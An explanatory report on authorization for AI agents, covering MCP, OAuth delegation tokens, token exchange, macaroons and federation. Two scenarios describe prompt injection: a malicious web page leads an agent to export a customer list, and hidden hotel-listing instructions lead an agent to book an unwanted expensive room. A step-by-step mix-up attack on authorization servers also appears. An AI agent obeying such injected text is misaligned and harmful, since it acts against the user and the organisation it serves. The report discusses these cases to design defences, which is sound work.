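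Alice sees no consent screen, and an administrator can withdraw the assistant's access for all users from one place. How quickly the withdrawal takes effect depends on how long tokens last. In Parecki's sample messages, the assertion expires after five minutes, but the access token lasts a day. He also warns that with a long-lived refresh token, a client might not return to the identity provider often enough for new policies to apply.

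*Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) announced on June 18, 2026 that the Model Context Protocol extension was stable. It names Okta as the first supported identity provider. Anthropic's Claude products and Microsoft's Visual Studio Code supported the extension as clients, and Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Figma, Granola, Linear and Supabase supported it as services.

Five days later Okta (2026) listed more than 25 early adopters, including assistants, services and companies that sell identity infrastructure. Okta planned to offer the supported applications to its workforce customers from August. WorkOS, an adopter that sells login software, reports that Claude's general release added Datadog, Notion and Slack. The extension is off by default and works only if the identity provider, the client and the service's authorization server all support it.

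This answers much of Posta's objection using OAuth parts, and he had himself called Parecki's approach sensible. It does not give each agent the separate identity he wanted, because the identity provider checks which application is asking, not which running copy of it. It also does not really connect an agent and a service that have never met, because the assistant and the calendar both already have a relationship with Alice's employer, which vouches for her and approves the connection. At home, she still depends on metadata documents and consent screens.

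### Mix-up attacks and the issuer check

A client that uses many authorization servers is vulnerable to a mix-up attack, in which an attacker who runs one of them gets the client to hand over a code issued by another. Security specialists have known about this risk in OAuth since 2016. Lauber, a product manager at Microsoft, argues in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that it matters more in MCP because more clients connect to more authorization servers, often ones not known in advance. Lauber illustrates the attack with a smart-home assistant and a pet-feeding service. Guinea pigs run the honest authorization server, and the attacker, a cat, has got its own server onto the service's list under a similar name.

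1. The user picks the cat's server by mistake, and the assistant sends the browser there.
2. The cat's server redirects the browser to the guinea pigs' server with a request that appears to come from the assistant.
3. The user sees a genuine consent page and approves. The guinea pigs' server sends the code to the assistant's normal redirect address.
4. The assistant began the flow with the cat's server, so it sends the code there, along with the secret PKCE verifier.
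5. The cat exchanges them for a token at the guinea pigs' server, keeps a copy and passes the token to the assistant. The feeding service works, and nobody notices.

The July 2026 rules add a check on the issuer, the web address that identifies an authorization server in its metadata. Before opening the browser, the assistant records the issuer of the server it has chosen. An honest authorization server includes its own issuer when it returns the code. Here the assistant would have recorded the cat's issuer but would receive the guinea pigs', so it would have to discard the code without sending it anywhere.

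OAuth's other known defense against mix-ups is to use a different redirect address for each authorization server. *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* (Lauber, 2026) explains that this does not work with metadata documents, MCP's solution to the registration problem, because a fixed file cannot list an address for every server a client might connect to.

The issuer check still has a gap. Clients must compare the issuer if they receive one, but the rules only recommend that authorization servers send it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* tells clients to proceed if no issuer arrives and the server has not advertised that it sends one. A malicious server has no reason to advertise this, so users remain exposed if the honest server leaves its issuer out. The maintainers expect to require servers to send it in a later revision.

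In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, a post on the Agentic AI Foundation's blog, Tabata (2026) writes that the July changes introduce no fundamentally new authorization concepts. But Hardt had told MCP's maintainers that their approach was "a novel usage of OAuth," because OAuth services traditionally deal with clients they have vetted. Both descriptions seem right, since MCP applies existing concepts among parties that have not vetted each other. The July rules draw on ten specifications, and the flaws Zhou and colleagues found suggest that many developers had trouble with the earlier, smaller set.

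### Open servers and the services behind them

Authorization remains optional in MCP, and many operators leave it out. Zhou and colleagues searched the public internet and found 7,973 working remote servers:

| Authentication | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

So OAuth and static keys are almost equally common among servers that require credentials. Most of the open servers the researchers sampled were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed more than 5,000 of a company's internal records, including customers' names and addresses. The survey would have missed many servers behind corporate firewalls, where practices may differ.

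Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, reports a much worse figure from July 2026, with 91.8% of 414 tested servers lacking OAuth. But he excluded servers that answered the initial connection with an authentication error, which is how a properly protected server should respond. His figure is therefore weak evidence of how common OAuth is across MCP.

MCP's rules also leave developers to work out much of the connection between an MCP server and the services behind it. An MCP server often needs its own access to another service, such as a database or a document store. The rules forbid it to pass along the token it received from Alice's assistant, so it has to get a separate token from the other service's authorization server. Developers must work out how to store that token and keep it tied to Alice's session.

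Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 made a second connection of this kind. Twelve servers used PKCE with the assistant but not with the service behind them. Seven let an attacker change a return address inside the second request, which could send the code to the attacker and let them take over the account.

An MCP server typically identifies itself to the service behind it with one client identifier, whichever assistant is calling. That service's own consent process may therefore not distinguish between assistants. For this reason, MCP requires a server with a fixed identifier to get Alice's consent for each dynamically registered client before sending her on to the other service.

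## Whether OAuth can show who gave an agent its authority

A service's records should show which agent acted and who gave it permission. Often they show only a person, because the agent logged in with that person's credentials, a practice engineers call impersonation.

### Agents that log in as people

The OpenID Foundation's community group on AI identity gave examples of agents using people's credentials in its March 2026 response to NIST. Insurance companies had agents making claim decisions while logged in as human adjusters. Private equity firms had assistants that used partners' credentials to read email and SharePoint files while researching acquisitions. Some production systems also stored tokens for agents that lasted four months, which makes a temporary credential nearly permanent. These examples are reports from the group's members, without company names, and not survey results.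 They show that the practice has reached regulated industries, but not how common it is there.

Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026) describes a scenario in which an agent uses an employee's token to reach a customer database, and a malicious web page tricks it into exporting the customer list at 2 a.m. An investigator would find a log showing that the employee ran an export she was entitled to run, with nothing to indicate that software did it or why.

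Some agents never request a token. They operate a browser in which Alice is already logged in, so the website receives their requests as part of her session, and OAuth provides no way to tell their actions from hers. Web Bot Auth, a proposal at the IETF, would have the company that runs the agent sign its web requests. The signature would show that software was browsing, but not what Alice had permitted. NIST notes that the FIDO Alliance, which sets standards for passwordless login, is looking at agent credentials tied to a user's identity, but that work is at an early stage.

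### Two identities in one token

Delegated authority replaces the borrowed login with a token that identifies both parties. Suppose Alice's employer runs a travel platform, and she asks an AI travel agent to arrange a trip. Leaving out the expiry time and the signature, its token might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "employer-authorization-server",
  "aud": "travel-platform",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" },
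  "scope": "flights:book hotels:book"
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the issuer vouches for. The "sub" claim (for subject) identifies Alice, whose authority the agent is using. The "act" claim (for actor) identifies the agent. The platform can log both and treat them differently, for instance by letting Alice, but not the agent, cancel a trip. Darinor points out that RFC 8693, the token exchange standard that defines these roles, dates from January 2020.

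The "act" claim identifies the agent that the server issued the token for, which may not be the software presenting it. Someone who steals an ordinary bearer token and uses it will appear in the log as that agent. DPoP prevents this by tying the token to a key. Flanagan (2026) reports in *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become* that in September the OAuth working group discussed another method, in which the client signs its web requests in a standard format.

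A harder problem is recording that Alice really chose this agent. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed three linked tokens in January 2025, nine months before South's white paper:

- An ordinary OpenID Connect ID token identifies Alice.
- An agent ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities and limits.
- A delegation token, which Alice signs, refers to the other two and states what the agent may do and until when.

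A service checks that the delegation token matches the other two tokens before granting access. The description of the agent's limits can matter as much as the agent's name. In one of the paper's examples, a physician's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's credentials. The agent can only read text, so it produces a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If the portal had received a description of this limit, it could have prompted a person to watch the video.

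Alice's signature is stronger evidence than a server's record that she clicked "approve", because the server can't forge her signature. But she would need a signing key and software to manage it, which ordinary OAuth doesn't require of users. The proposal comes from a research paper and is not a draft standard.

Thilina and Dissanayaka (2025), in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, stay closer to the existing OAuth flow:

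1. The application sends Alice's browser to the authorization server with a new parameter, "requested_actor", that identifies the travel agent.
2. Alice consents to that agent acting for her, and the server returns an authorization code.
3. The application redeems the code and includes an "actor_token", which authenticates the agent.
4. The server issues an access token that records Alice, the agent and the application that connected them.

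This draft was an individual submission that no working group adopted. Its last revision was on August 25, 2025, and it expired on February 26, 2026.

Others have continued the work in two drafts from the summer of 2026, neither of which is a standard. *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) covers consent, agent identification and narrower tokens for sub-agents without defining any new claims or OAuth endpoints. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which Parecki co-wrote, combines several OAuth extensions and adds evidence of the user's consent.

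The difficulty now is choosing among the proposals. At a June 1 meeting, the OAuth working group looked at seven delegation drafts and discussed whether to combine them or whether it was too early to do so (IETF 2026, minutes). Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) cites a count of more than 70 individual drafts proposed to the group. Two companies today can therefore both put Alice in "sub" and her agent in "act" but use different procedures to establish that she agreed.

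### Handing work to a sub-agent

The travel agent now passes the hotel booking to a specialized sub-agent. It could forward its own token, but the sub-agent would then be able to book flights too, and the log would attribute its actions to the travel agent. Token exchange avoids both problems. The sub-agent sends the authorization server the travel agent's token and proof of its own identity, and asks for permission to book hotels. If the server's policy allows this, it issues a new token:

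```
{
  "iss": "employer-authorization-server",
  "aud": "travel-platform",
  "sub": "alice",
  "act": {
    "sub": "hotel-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "travel-agent" }
  },
  "scope": "hotels:book"
}
```

The outer "act" identifies the current actor, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. RFC 8693 requires the platform to base access decisions on the token's top-level claims and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The platform can log that the travel agent was involved, but it isn't supposed to refuse the booking because it distrusts that agent. The authorization server has to decide whether to trust the travel agent before it issues the token.

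The list of actors is also only as reliable as the server that wrote it, because only the server signs the token. The travel agent doesn't sign anything to confirm that it handed over the work. RFC 8693 doesn't require every exchange to record an actor or narrow the scope, so a server can follow the standard and still issue a token that names only Alice, which allows impersonation again. Darinor describes the delegation chain as one "nobody enforces yet".

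Macaroons and Biscuits, two other token formats, let the travel agent narrow its own token without contacting the server. A macaroon does this with HMAC, a hash that depends on a secret key. Here *k* is a key that only the issuer and the service hold:

s₀ = HMAC(*k*, token identifier)

s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "hotel bookings only")

The travel agent starts with s₀, adds the restriction, and computes s₁. It gives the sub-agent the restricted token with s₁ but without s₀. The sub-agent can add another restriction, such as a price limit, by computing s₂ from s₁. It can't remove the first restriction, because that would require s₀, which can't be computed from s₁. The platform uses *k* to recompute the sequence and checks that the result matches. Biscuits use public-key signatures instead, so any service with the issuer's public key can check a token without being able to create one.

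| | Token exchange | Macaroons and Biscuits |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | A request to the server at every handover | No request needed |
| Revocation | The server can refuse new exchanges, but existing tokens may work until they expire | The issuer may not know which narrower tokens exist, so services need a current list of cancelled ones |
| Proof of the chain | The server can list the actors and sign the list | The cryptography proves that nobody removed a restriction, but not, by default, who added it |

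Suppose Alice cancels the trip after the sub-agent has received its token. With token exchange, the server can refuse further requests at once, though tokens already issued still take the usual time to stop working. With a macaroon, the platform can reject every token derived from the original, but only after it receives notice that the original is no longer valid. Checking online for every booking would lose much of the speed that made offline narrowing attractive.

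In its response, the OpenID Foundation asks for token lifetimes of minutes, real-time revocation checks, and a way to shut down one agent without affecting its user or other agents. It also suggests using its Shared Signals Framework, a standard for notifying other systems about security events. Limiting how many times a token can be used would also help. If the sub-agent's token permits only one booking, Alice can end up with at most one unwanted hotel room when revocation comes late.

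Token exchange is better for companies that need to know who acted, because it has a standard place for the actors' names and a server that can apply policy at each step. It is also becoming easier to adopt. Amazon has added it to Cognito, its login service for developers, according to *Amazon Cognito Adds Token Exchange, So Agents Stop Forwarding User Tokens* (2026). An agent can now trade a user's token for one that works at a single downstream service. Offline narrowing suits agents that pass on many small tasks quickly, or that can't reliably reach the server.

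A separate draft standard, transaction tokens, covers long chains inside one company. The IETF's *Web Authorization Protocol (oauth) Internet Drafts* describes them as carrying the identities of the user and the software through a series of internal calls. Without a mechanism like this, the last service in a four-step chain may receive only the last agent's identity. In its March response, the Foundation acknowledged that few systems had implemented transaction tokens.

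### Crossing into another trust domain

The employer's server can't issue tokens for a hotel chain that runs its own authorization server. Identity chaining, an OAuth working group draft, connects the two:

1. The hotel agent asks the employer's server to exchange its token for a signed statement addressed to the hotel chain's server.
2. The hotel agent presents the statement to the hotel chain's server.
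3. That server checks the signature, applies its own policy and issues an access token for the hotel's booking service.

The ID-JAG assertion behind Enterprise-Managed Authorization is a more specific version of this method. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, in November 2025 identity chaining was in working group last call, the group's final review before it sends a draft on for wider approval.

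The record of who acted can become less complete when it passes from one organization to another. The draft allows servers to translate identifiers and leave out claims, so the employer might not tell the hotel which internal agents were involved. This protects confidential information, but an investigator at the hotel would then need the employer's help to trace the booking.

The method also assumes that the hotel chain already trusts the employer's server. Administrators can exchange keys by hand with a few business partners, but not with thousands of employers. In its response, the OpenID Foundation attributes many of the risks around agents to hand-maintained lists and unsigned metadata. It recommends a way to distribute trust, such as OpenID Federation.

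Under OpenID Federation, the hotel's server fetches a description signed by the employer, which names an organization that vouches for the employer, such as an industry association. The server then fetches the association's signed statement about the employer. It repeats this process up the chain until it reaches a trust anchor, an authority whose key it already trusts. Each authority can limit what those below it may do. The Foundation wants servers to refuse access whenever a check fails instead of falling back on old settings.

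This lets the hotel confirm that the employer's server is a recognized issuer, but the hotel still has to rely on that issuer's claim that Alice gave permission. The two sides also need a shared trust anchor. In the response, large organizations are expected to run their own anchors, and smaller ones and individuals to rely on someone else's. The Foundation publishes OpenID Federation, so its recommendation is not neutral, though decentralized identifiers also depend on trusted issuers.

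### Approval, shared channels and intent

Even a complete record of delegation is of little use if Alice approved everything without reading it. CIBA requests can include a short message describing the action, which helps her judge each request but doesn't reduce the number she receives. Preset policies do reduce it, and the OpenID Foundation recommends in its response that the authorization system enforce them, so that compliance doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

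South and colleagues suggest setting fixed rules for ordinary cases and requiring the agent to ask for approval of anything the rules neither allow nor forbid. Because few people can write such rules, a language model would draft them from the user's instructions. For example, a user might let an agent edit a project's folders but not the financial folders. The model would turn this into a list of permitted and forbidden folders, which the user would correct before it took effect. The user would then review one policy instead of hundreds of requests, but any mistake they missed would affect every later action. The paper leaves testing how reliably the model translates instructions into rules for future work.

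Shared channels, like the one where a chief financial officer's agent might reveal salaries, are harder because OAuth's model assumes that one person grants access to one client. In its response, the Foundation asks whose permissions should apply when the twelve people in a channel have different ones. The safest answer is the intersection, so the agent may use only what all twelve are allowed to see. The agent would then keep salaries out of the channel but could send them to the officer privately.

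This rule works only if the system that enforces it knows who is in the channel. The token's "sub" claim identifies the officer but not the other people in the channel, so the chat application has to supply the list of members and update it as people join. The intersection can also make the agent nearly useless in a large channel, because if one contractor isn't allowed to see the sales figures, the agent can't discuss them with the other eleven members.

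A token can also be valid while the agent does something Alice never wanted. Suppose she asks for a room near her conference, and hidden instructions in a hotel listing cause the agent to book an expensive room across town. The token correctly identifies Alice and the agent, and its scope covers hotel bookings. Delegation lets people see afterwards that an agent made the booking, but it doesn't prevent the booking.

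The best defense South and colleagues offer is to restrict the resources an agent can use, with rules that ordinary software enforces. If the token permits only hotels in one district for under $300 a night, the hidden instructions can't get the agent past those limits, even if they completely mislead the model. The agent could still choose a bad hotel within them. The researchers accept that such rules handle open-ended tasks poorly, and they consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to enforce security on their own.

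Better records would help settle the dispute. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) argues that existing logs capture isolated events but don't consistently represent delegation or the user's intent. It proposes linking the user's intent, the delegation, the authorization and the action. The IETF held an exploratory session called AUDIT on this subject in November 2026. A record of Alice's request would show that she asked for a room near the conference, though people could still disagree about what counts as "near".

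### Which agent, and how much to reveal

The "act" claim in Alice's token contains "travel-agent", which could mean the product or the copy working for her. According to a July 2026 IETF draft, services, including MCP servers, can't tell apart copies that share one client identifier. A service that blocks a compromised copy therefore blocks all of them.

*OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertions using Actor Tokens* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a signed token that identifies one running copy of a client to the authorization server. All copies still share a client identifier, so an administrator could block either one copy or the whole product. The proposal overlaps with the work of WIMSE, an IETF group that develops identities for running software. WIMSE has adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft on best practices for agents that builds on OAuth and WIMSE's own work. Adoption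 means the group has taken on the draft, not approved it as a standard.

The two groups discussed the question at IETF 127 in San Francisco in November. According to Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, they talked about how OAuth's client identifiers have blurred the distinction between a piece of software and one running instance of it. She gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what the service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know. She reports no decision from the discussion.

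Stopping a compromised copy of an agent requires an instance identifier, while blocking a faulty product requires only a software identifier. Neither is enough to predict how an agent will behave, because two copies of the same model with different instructions can act very differently. In its response, the OpenID Foundation lists this behavioral context as a separate kind of identity and says existing frameworks can't represent it.

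More detail also makes it easier to track the person behind the agent. Flanagan compares someone who visits several airline websites with someone who tells an agent to find an affordable flight that accommodates a medical condition and lets her attend a job interview without her employer finding out. A record of the request to the agent reveals her health, budget and plans. If every service receives the same identifier for her or her agent, the services can combine their data about her.

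Flanagan replies that a service can often verify authority without learning who granted it. The hotel needs to know that somebody will pay and that the agent may book, but may not need to know why Alice is traveling. OpenID Connect already allows an identity provider to give each service a different identifier for the same person. South and colleagues point to verifiable credentials, which would let Alice's agent disclose only the facts a service requires.

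These methods make it harder for services to match their records, but somebody still has to be able to connect the booking to Alice if there is a dispute. Her identity provider could keep that link, as the person server does in AAuth. The provider would then have a record of many of the services her agents use, and Alice would have to trust it not to misuse that record.
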